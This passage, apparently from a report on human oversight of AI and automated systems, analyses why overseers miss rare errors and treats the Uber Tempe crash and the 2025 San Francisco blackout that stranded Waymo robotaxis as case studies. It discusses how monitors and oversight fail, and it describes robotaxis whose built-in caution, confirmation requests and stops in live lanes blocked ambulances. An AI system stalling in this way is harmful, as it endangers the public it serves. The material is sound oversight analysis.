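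Pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first thing to go wrong in the experiment, but only 23% when something else had already failed. Part of this gap may arise because more of the studies of first failures used a display that draws a path through the sky for the pilot to follow, which tends to keep the pilot's eyes inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 41% of events on the instrument panel, whether or not something else had already failed.

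A conference version, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), drew on 35 studies and gives the same 50% and 23%. However, the two versions differ on where pilots miss more events. The conference version reports that pilots missed 55% of events outside and 19% inside, while the journal version reports 29% outside and 39% inside. The contrast between first and later failures therefore seems safer to use.

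Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, studied ordinary drivers and varied only how often a hazard appeared. Participants watched dashboard videos lasting a third of a second and reported whether each one showed something that would require a driver to respond, such as a pedestrian or a car braking suddenly. Each experiment had 16 participants, except the one with the rarest hazards, which had 32.

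| Share of clips with a hazard | Feedback | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | After every clip | 18.2% |
| 4% | After every clip | 39.7% |
| 10% | After every clip | 36.6% |
| 1% | After every clip | 56.9% |
| 50% | No feedback on individual clips | 23.6% |
| 4% | No feedback on individual clips | 26.6% |

People miss more of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It also appears when people search luggage X-rays for weapons. In the driving study, the effect remained when participants could correct their answers, so they were not simply pressing the wrong key out of habit.

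Nor did they become worse at telling hazards from ordinary traffic. Instead, they demanded more evidence before reporting a hazard. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% when hazards became rare, while misses rose. Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for such tasks, measures the two things separately. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell a hazard from its absence. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person requires, with zero as the neutral point. In the standard model, the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is

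c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

where p is the share of clips with a hazard. With p at 4%, d′ at about 2.5 and equal costs, the best criterion is 1.27. The participants' average was 0.99, up from 0.24 when half the clips had hazards. So if every mistake mattered equally, they were, if anything, not cautious enough about crying wolf. On a real road a miss costs far more than needless braking, and if it costs 24 times as much, the best criterion goes back to zero. The trouble is that everyday experience consists almost entirely of false alarms. A driver who brakes for nothing notices at once, which teaches her to brake less.

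Kosovicheva and colleagues also told one group about the effect and urged them to look out for rare hazards, but this made no significant difference. The participants watched very short clips at home, and no AI was involved, so the percentages will not transfer directly to a safety driver, although the direction of the effect probably will.

Even a moderate drop in the share of errors an overseer catches can leave many more uncorrected. Suppose an AI system makes one error in 1,000 decisions, and its overseer caught 95% of errors in tests where errors were common. Over a million decisions, the company would expect 50 of the 1,000 errors to remain uncorrected. If the overseer catches only 65% when errors are rare, 350 remain, seven times as many. The company may then assume in its safety case that the overseer reduces errors twentyfold, when the true reduction is less than threefold.

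Her job is also more discouraging than the 65% catch rate makes it sound. If she objects to just 1.4% of the correct decisions, she raises about 14,000 needless objections while making 650 real catches. A manager who sees those numbers may well tell her to object less often.

### When the advice itself is wrong

A human overseer often sees the AI system's answer as well as the case itself, and a wrong answer can make her judgment worse than if she had worked alone. Automation bias can lead her to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the system gave no warning.

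Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge how urgently patients needed care. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while inaccurate ones made it much worse. With so few licensed nurses, the result is mostly about students. Still, it shows that staff performance changes with the AI's, so a hospital can't test the two separately and then combine their scores.

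Experience may protect people from an AI system's errors less than one would hope. DHInsights reports experiments in which an AI system wrongly labelled fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Physicians still believed in the difference after seeing the patients' outcomes, even when the treatment had no effect. They did no better than lay people in an earlier study.

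In a larger experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, sent 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could find the fair mark by counting. Four answers were correct in the harsh version, which made the fair mark 8, and only one was correct in the lenient version, which made it 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had.

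When a harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' own marks ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark. When it was labelled as an AI's, they ended up 1.59 points away. After statistical adjustment, the AI label accounted for a difference of 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance under the colleague label. The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks. Teachers who thought the AI was competent were more inclined to leave its harsh mark unchanged.

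The 1.39 is at least as troubling as the 22% that has attracted attention. The original mark was three points out and the teachers had the correct answer in front of them, yet their marks were on average still well short of it, even when no AI was mentioned. People anchor on the first answer they see. The experiment did not vary how rare errors were, so it cannot show whether a long run of correct AI marks would have made this worse. Megalokonomou said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

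Doctors also do poorly at checking text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

Overseers can also trust an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that on average seeing the predictions did not improve their work. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, though both partly reflect the same scan. A hospital that responds to automation bias by telling its staff to distrust the AI may therefore lead them to reject correct advice along with the errors. Overseers need to learn when to distrust the AI,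 and they have little chance to learn this for failures that are rare.

### The crash in Tempe

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, even though its only occupant, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, was travelling at just over 40 miles an hour.

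The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but discarded its record of where she had been each time it reclassified her, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system determined that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had built a one-second delay into its system because earlier false alarms had made its cars brake hard. During that second the system did nothing, and Uber relied on the human operator to step in. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter, that braking avoided the collision in 17.

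Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about a second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers argued that she was only listening to it and had been reading work messages on another phone, but the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Tempe police calculated that a driver watching the road could have stopped about 40 feet short of Herzberg.

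In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two operators in each car to one. Cameras filmed the remaining operator, but the NTSB found that supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In its 2019 report, the board gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its failure to deal with their complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

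In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person the state prosecuted, for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, and so protect the system and its makers, even though that person had little control over what happened. She named this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

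One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand at night with confusing readings, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation, which had given them little practice for that moment and then returned control to them when the aircraft was hardest to fly.

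The Tempe crash fits the idea in some respects. Only the overseer, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. The company had decided how many people sat in the car, whether the Volvo's automatic braking could engage and how late the alarm would sound. Vasquez could not change these decisions, each of which made a lapse of attention more likely or more deadly.

But Elish's term is meant for people with limited control, and Vasquez had a good deal of control. She had a working brake, several seconds and a simple task. Dullness seems a poor excuse for an overseer who was not watching. Uber also faced some consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, lost its permission to test in Arizona, stopped testing on public roads for about nine months, and sold the self-driving unit in 2020. The NTSB cannot impose penalties, but it put Uber's failings on the public record.

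So the crumple zone idea describes who faced criminal blame better than who faced consequences. The deeper difficulty is that Vasquez and Uber could each truthfully point to the other's failure. Vasquez failed at a task that Uber had good reason to think people would fail at, and her failure does not excuse Uber's.

A forum could separate the operator's fault from the company's by asking how many ordinary, careful people would have braked in the same seat. If nearly all of them would have, much of the blame belongs to the operator who did not. If half would have missed the danger, as the pilots did with the first failure outside the window, the company was relying on protection it did not have. Uber was unusually well placed to find out, because it had hours of video of its operators at work and could have counted how often they looked at their phones.

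### Can training and design fix it?

Defenders of human oversight can accept all these figures and reply that most describe overseers who had little help. Airports and airlines have worked on this problem for decades and have several remedies.

The easiest measure is to warn people that the AI can err. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that 93% of participants who had heard this later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. However, these participants estimated that at least a fifth of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Warning people had no measurable effect for road hazards that appeared in 10% of clips or fewer, so it may help mainly where errors are common.

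Alarms can direct attention to the right place if they come early enough, which they did not in Tempe. Cars can also remind drivers to keep watching. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still hit the object, many apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. This result counts against treating eye monitoring as proof of oversight.

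Rotating overseers helps with fatigue. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline disappeared. But a rested overseer still encounters very few errors. The road-hazard sessions lasted about half an hour and offered a break every 60 clips, and people still missed the rare hazards.

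Airlines prepare pilots for rare failures mainly through drills, and the gap between 50% and 23% in the cockpit studies suggests that even one earlier failure makes pilots more alert. But the drills have to be unpredictable. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, found that airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented in the way they had practised, and much less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, trained two groups of ten pilots on similar problems. The group whose exercises varied unpredictably did better in a later surprise test.

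The most direct remedy is to have overseers see errors more often. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then show the screener whether she found them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that in laboratory searches, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people alert later, when targets were rare.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a version of this on a commercial platform. Their 290 participants competed for small prizes by sorting images of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and others. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and blasts always made up 20% of these. For the remaining third, participants received the correct answer as feedback, and the researchers set the share of blasts at either 20% or 50%.

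When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the other images. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms, leaving the two kinds of error more evenly balanced. The real frequency of blasts stayed the same while people saw them more often in the feedback. A company can therefore change how readily its overseers flag a failure without waiting for more failures. It still has to decide how many false alarms to accept, and the failures that matter most here are far rarer than 20%.

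Asking several people is a less reliable solution than it sounds. In an earlier experiment, where blasts were 10% of the images, individuals missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each reviewer catches a rare error with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Three reviewers who each catch 40% would together catch 35%. If an objection from any one of them were enough, they would catch 78%, at the price of many more false alarms.

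Epping and colleagues got more out of the group by asking for probabilities instead of yes or no. People's estimates for blasts were too low, but consistently so, which meant that the researchers could correct them:

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability, q is the corrected one, and α and β come from the images whose answers are known. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, groups of nine giving yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. With both the individual estimates and the group average corrected, the groups missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The method suits work such as reading scans, where getting nine opinions is at least conceivable, but not safety driving, where a decision may be needed within two seconds.

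Planting errors adds work as well. If an AI system errs once in 1,000 decisions, a company has to add about 110 false decisions for every 1,000 real ones to raise the share of errors to 10%, and nearly 1,000 to raise it to half. It also needs a reliable way to remove them afterwards so that, for example, no patient gets a planted diagnosis.

In return, the company can measure what share of planted errors its overseers catch during ordinary shifts and use that figure in the safety case in place of the 95% from the original tests. By the 3/n rule, catching 60 planted errors in a row would support a claim that the overseers miss at most 5%. That claim covers only errors like the planted ones, not kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The method is also limited mainly to systems where the overseer has time to review a decision before it takes effect, since a company cannot send a test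 car towards a real pedestrian to check whether the driver is paying attention.

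## What a system should do when it cannot cope

A company cannot list every rare condition in advance, and a human overseer may miss the ones it left out. But the company can still decide what the system will do when it meets a condition it cannot handle. A forum can question that decision even if nobody foresaw the condition that arose.

### Stopping, degrading and carrying on

A fallback is what a system or a person does when normal operation cannot continue. The usual fallback for an AI system that reads scans is to pass the scan to a radiologist, and for a driverless taxi it is to stop.

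A fail-safe design goes into a harmless state when something fails. On a train, air pressure in a pipe keeps the brakes off, so if the pipe bursts, the brakes come on and the train stops. A fail-operational design keeps working after a failure, for cases where stopping would be dangerous. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so it carries several flight computers, and a twin-engine aircraft must be able to reach an airport on one engine.

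Graceful degradation means losing functions in steps instead of all at once. When an Airbus loses reliable speed readings, its computers drop some automatic protections but still carry out the pilot's commands. Air France flight 447 degraded this way before it crashed, so the method helps only if whoever takes over the lost functions can perform them.

Whether stopping is safe also depends on where the system stops. A burning train should normally leave a tunnel before it stops. A car can stop within seconds almost anywhere, but if it stops in front of a fire station, it could block fire engines and endanger the people waiting for them.

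When an automated car cannot or should not continue a trip, the goal is what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that defines levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person has to take over when the system signals, while at level 4, which covers driverless taxis, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

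A driverless taxi can also request remote assistance before it abandons its trip. The assistant views the car's sensor data and answers a question or suggests a path but, unlike a remote driver, does not steer. The trip is paused while the car waits for an answer, and on one evening in San Francisco hundreds of cars were left waiting in this way.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car could also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. That evening, requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them. Some cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers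 to swerve around them.

Most of the times given below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) filed its account in January. SFMTA filed the city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), in February, also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The time of the public announcement comes from Mission Local (2025).

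| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume |
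| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo about a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a car blocking the way to another fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day |
| Just after 7:00 p.m. | Waymo announces the suspension |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. For the second fire, the city messaged robotaxi companies at 5:32 to avoid the area, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes later. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it probably on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the public was making about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*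 reports that the mayor phoned Waymo's co-chief executive and asked her to get the cars off the road.

The hotline had failed before. During another city emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. Waymo therefore had six months' warning that emergency crews might be unable to reach it, even if it did not foresee a blackout on this scale.

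### How many cars stopped?

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about 1.9 per car. A Waymo spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco a matching figure of just over 800 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA (2026), the county's transport planning agency, says over 1,500 stalled. Both seem to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

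The count of 1,593 stops is an imperfect measure of the trouble. It is meant to cover stops where a car needed outside help to proceed, but Waymo points out that it includes some caused by ordinary traffic. On the other hand, a forty-minute stop counts the same as a two-minute one. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved about 62 others, including some that had parked out of the way.

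Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) highlights that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that they could recognise a dark signal. Even if every long stop had happened at one, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. But the figure does not show how many crossings came after a long wait, and a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes before crossing may well count as a success.

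The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. The city documented at least four incidents in which its emergency crews had moved a car, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA expects that its records miss many incidents, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The ambulance and the two fires are therefore better evidence of harm than any of the totals.

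City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" and said Waymo had not suspended the service at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. He apologised more clearly for the phone line than for the decision to let cars wait in junctions. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's head of emergency management, objected that her colleagues had become roadside assistance for a private company. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

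### How a small shortage makes a long queue

Waymo's filing does not give the number of confirmation requests, so the numbers here are invented to show how such a backlog forms.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 remote assistants who take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request about once every 50 minutes because of a local problem, such as a double-parked van or a fallen branch, and the fleet averages 20 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the number in any one minute follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. More than 40 would then arrive in only about one minute a month, and the assistants would soon catch up. From normal days alone, a manager could reasonably conclude that the team was twice as large as necessary.

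In a blackout, every car meets dark signals. If each one now sends a request every 20 minutes, 50 arrive every minute and ten of them go unanswered:

requests waiting after an hour = (50 − 40) × 60 = 600

wait for the newest request = 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes

Five more assistants would have prevented the queue. Without them, it keeps growing even though everyone is working at full speed. Even if requests fell back to 20 a minute, the team would need another half an hour to clear the 600 already waiting.

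The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In a real fleet they would slow down, because a waiting car does not reach another junction. With exactly 1,000 cars, the queue would level off at about 200, each waiting five minutes, since the 800 cars still moving would send 40 requests a minute. That would still leave a fifth of the fleet standing in the road, and the congestion could make other cars send more requests.

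The staffing plan fails because it treats the cars' requests as unrelated. An insurer would make the same mistake if it insured a thousand houses on one flood plain but set aside only enough money to cover house fires in different towns.

Growth can make the shortage worse. Random peaks are smaller relative to average demand in a large fleet, so a company can employ fewer assistants per car. With 10,000 cars and the same margin of about 4.5 standard deviations, it needs capacity for about 264 requests a minute (200 + 4.5 × √200). That takes 132 assistants, instead of the 200 it would need at the smaller fleet's ratio. If one event made every car send a request every 20 minutes, 500 would arrive each minute. Nearly half would go unanswered, compared with a fifth in the smaller fleet.

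A fleet spread over many cities is less exposed to surges in requests, because a blackout in one city doesn't change the number of requests from the others. Waymo, which has this advantage, said at the March hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. Requests from San Francisco still overwhelmed them in December, which suggests that the surge was large, the company had little spare capacity, or it was slow to move staff to the city's requests.

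The blackout also weakened the other backups. Remote assistance needs a connection, and the blackout knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant may have to free them in a particular order. If requests were handled first come, first served, a car blocking an ambulance could wait behind 599 others. Smith suspects that across the industry, poor systems for sorting requests make delays worse than understaffing alone would.

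The same arithmetic applies wherever an AI system hands the cases it cannot handle to a person. An AI system that refers 5% of scans to radiologists may refer 50% after the hospital changes its scanner, which would give the radiologists ten times as many referred scans to read.

### Does a stop in a live lane count?

Smith thinks the definition of a minimal risk condition is partly to blame, and had been pressing for a change for four years before the blackout. The definition sets no minimum standard that a stop must meet, so a company can argue that a car standing in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition because it is stable and not moving. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane "in a way that a human driver would not" arguably belongs at level 3, not level 4.

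The reclassification would matter because a level 3 car needs someone ready to take over. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat, and if it depends on a remote assistant who may be 15 minutes away, it has no dependable fallback. A regulator who adopted Smith's minimum standard could ask a company to show that its cars would stop and where they would wait.

A strict ban on stopping in a lane would go too far, because a car with a broken axle cannot leave the lane. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this, since human drivers break down there too. The harder objection is that moving out of the way can be more dangerous than staying put. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi that had hit a pedestrian dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. A minimum standard must therefore consider what the car can detect around it. Staying still is usually right after a collision,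 but at a dark junction, a car that can detect enough to continue can usually reach the kerb.

Waymo defends the confirmation requests as cautious. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), the company's counsel told the commission in January that it had built in a "bias" towards asking during the early stages of its service, and that this had worked in smaller outages. The reasoning is sound for a single car, because drivers at dark junctions do not always take turns, a wrong decision can kill somebody, and a check normally takes only a few seconds.

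The balance changes when the whole fleet is waiting for checks. If a check prevented one injury in every 100,000 crossings, checking all 7,000 crossings that day would have prevented 0.07 injuries on average, which seems too little to justify blocking ambulances. If it prevented one in every 1,000, the checks would have prevented seven injuries, and the gridlock might have been worth it. Waymo was in the best position to estimate this rate. It said after the blackout that it was refining the checks to match its current scale, so it had apparently kept a rule from its early days while the fleet grew many times larger. It seems more useful for a regulator to ask Waymo why it kept that rule than to ask about what the cars did at 5 p.m.

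The company could also have set a time limit on the request. A car that got no answer within a minute could cross as it would at any four-way stop, if its own assessment was good enough, or otherwise pull over at the nearest safe place. Some cars would then make mistakes that an assistant would have caught. But Waymo's assistants also make mistakes, as the one in Michigan did when a car in Austin sent a question about a school bus.

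### Proof of readiness as fleets grow

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the Cyprus Mail that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now require some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to regulate remote operations and ensure there is a backup for a catastrophic failure. Both would require companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets passed a certain size.

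The queue example supports their point about fleet size, provided one event can affect most of the fleet. Tow trucks can remove a dozen stalled cars, but several hundred can block the roads the trucks need. An earthquake could also damage roads, start fires and cut communications for days, at a time when residents may need those roads to leave.

Smith notes two proposals for such planning that predate the blackout. A federal advisory committee recommended scenario planning and emergency plans for transport in late 2024, and Smith and Matt Wansley had called for plans covering lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. These proposals count heavily against Waymo's use of the word "novel" in its filing, since they suggest the event was foreseeable. Waymo can fairly reply that engineers can't work out how many requests to expect from a general warning about emergencies.

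SFMTA asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Companies would consult the city about the plans, test them with city agencies in tabletop or road exercises, and share the number, duration and location of stops. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking, because its cars had crossed the vast majority of dark signals successfully and it had already identified improvements. It also opposed a fixed response time for customer support, saying that staffing needs change as the technology improves.

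Waymo is right that a detailed staffing rule could soon be out of date, which is a reason to regulate the result instead, for example by limiting how long a car may block a road or an emergency crew may wait on the phone. A company could then meet the limit with more staff, fewer requests or an earlier suspension. But it cannot easily prove in advance that it will meet the limit in an earthquake. A joint exercise would at least show the city whether anyone answers the hotline, which it cannot learn from staff numbers.

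### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo told the commission that it had installed an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the queue example, after eight minutes 80 requests are waiting and the wait has reached two minutes. An alert at that point would give managers much more time to act. In December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged. Suspending service early matters because the cars still have to drive home through the same dark junctions, which may be why so many reports reached the city after 5:55 p.m.

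The company can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars context and reduces the number of requests. This is probably the more important change, because one correct decision about a region can make hundreds of requests unnecessary, while an extra assistant answers two a minute. However, a wrong decision would affect every car in the region.

At the hearing, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, its training for hotline staff and its system for prioritizing problems. It would not say how many staff it had added or commit to feeding the city's messages about areas to avoid directly into its software. Since July 2026, a California law has required that emergency crews be able to reach a person at the company within 30 seconds.

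Other kinds of emergency have continued to strand the cars. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that the cars had also blocked traffic. An electric car can wait safely only while it has enough charge left to move when the road clears, so a fallback of waiting also needs a limit based on the battery. In November, several Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets where the water was up to three feet deep (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). Stopping short of deep water may well be the right decision, but a stopped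 car can still block lanes that remain open.

Dark signals caused neither event, so the two events do not show that the blackout update failed. They do suggest that Waymo had prepared better for a repeat of the December blackout than for other events that trap many cars at once, even one whose date was known in advance.

The magazine Fast Company later reviewed hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. A Ukrainian summary, GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, reports that Waymo's fleet had grown to more than 4,000 vehicles and that Cummings estimated each such stoppage took about 20 minutes to resolve. The San Francisco mayor's office had come to think that robotaxis worked well in ordinary conditions but failed in unusual ones. The city now uses geofences, or digital map boundaries, to keep the cars away from large events. This works for a fireworks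 display, but nobody can set the boundary for a blackout before it starts.

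## Records, investigation and disclosure after an incident

After the December blackout, San Francisco and Waymo disagreed about how many stalled cars the city's emergency crews had moved. Such disagreements are common after rare failures, because few people are watching for the event and the company usually holds the best evidence on its computers. How well a forum can judge the failure depends on what the system recorded, who can read the record, and when the company hands it over.

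### Logs, explanations and causes

To reconstruct a failure, an investigator needs to know what inputs the system received, which software version was running, what the system did, which alarms went off and how people responded. She also needs the time of each event, taken from clocks that agree. In Austin, a Waymo car sent a question about a school bus to a human assistant in Michigan, who gave the wrong answer. If the log had shown only that the car drove past the bus, an investigator might have blamed the software for the assistant's mistake.

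A log is a record of events. An explanation is someone's account of why they happened, and a finding of cause is an explanation that an investigator has tested against the alternatives. In the Tempe crash, the log showed that Uber's software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg. One explanation was that these changes kept the software from predicting her path. The NTSB weighed that explanation against the failings of the operator and the company before it named a probable cause.

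With conventional software, an engineer can often trace an event in the log to a particular rule in the program. A neural network's log may show that the network gave an object a 30% chance of being a pedestrian, but not why, because the reason is spread across millions of numbers. Engineers can make a heat map of the pixels that seem to have mattered, and a language model can write out reasons for its own action, but either explanation can misidentify what produced the output.

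Replay provides firmer evidence. Investigators run the recorded inputs through the same version of the software. If it behaves as it did during the incident, they can change one thing at a time, a method called counterfactual simulation. SMIRK's developers, for example, could change the construction worker's clothes and see whether the system still rejected him. If it didn't, they would know that the clothes mattered, even without knowing how the network uses them.

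Replaying an incident in simulation requires the exact software and settings in use at the time, so a company that updates its cars every few weeks has to keep the old versions. Replay also becomes less reliable as the simulation departs from what happened. If the simulated car brakes a second earlier, somebody has to guess what the driver behind would have done. AI agents are harder to replay, because their choices often include a random element and the websites they visited may have changed.

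Some researchers want to use counterfactuals to help settle responsibility. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes two measures for this, agency and an intention quotient. Suppose that at a given moment a car's possible actions could have made a collision anywhere from 10% to 90% likely, and its actual driving made it 30% likely. The range of 80 points is the car's agency, meaning how much it could affect the outcome. The intention quotient is (30 − 10) ÷ 80, or 25%. If both figures are high across many similar simulated situations, that is evidence that the software was pursuing the collision and not merely failing to avoid it. This arithmetic can't establish intention in the full sense of the word, but the method at least requires investigators to state what else the car could have done.

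### Recorders and the duty to keep logs

Aviation solved much of the recording problem decades ago with crash-proof recorders. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots and other autonomous systems should carry an equivalent. The box would store what the machine sensed and decided, without making ethical judgements itself, so that investigators could work out what went wrong.

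| Instrument | What it records | How much it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Speed, altitude, control positions and many other measurements | At least 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech and other sounds | 2 hours, or 25 on newer aircraft |
| Data storage system for automated driving | When the system was on, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, serious faults | 2,500 events, meant to cover about six months |
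| Ethical black box (a proposal) | Sensor data, internal state and decisions | Not fixed |
| Logs under the EU AI Act | Events that help people identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months |

Limited storage can cause evidence to be lost after an incident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and overwrote the emergency before anyone saved the recording.

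The data storage system for automated driving comes from United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane until they ask the driver to take over. The system is mainly meant to establish whether the person or the car was driving. It does not have to store what the car perceived, so it would be little help in explaining why a car drove into a mirror.

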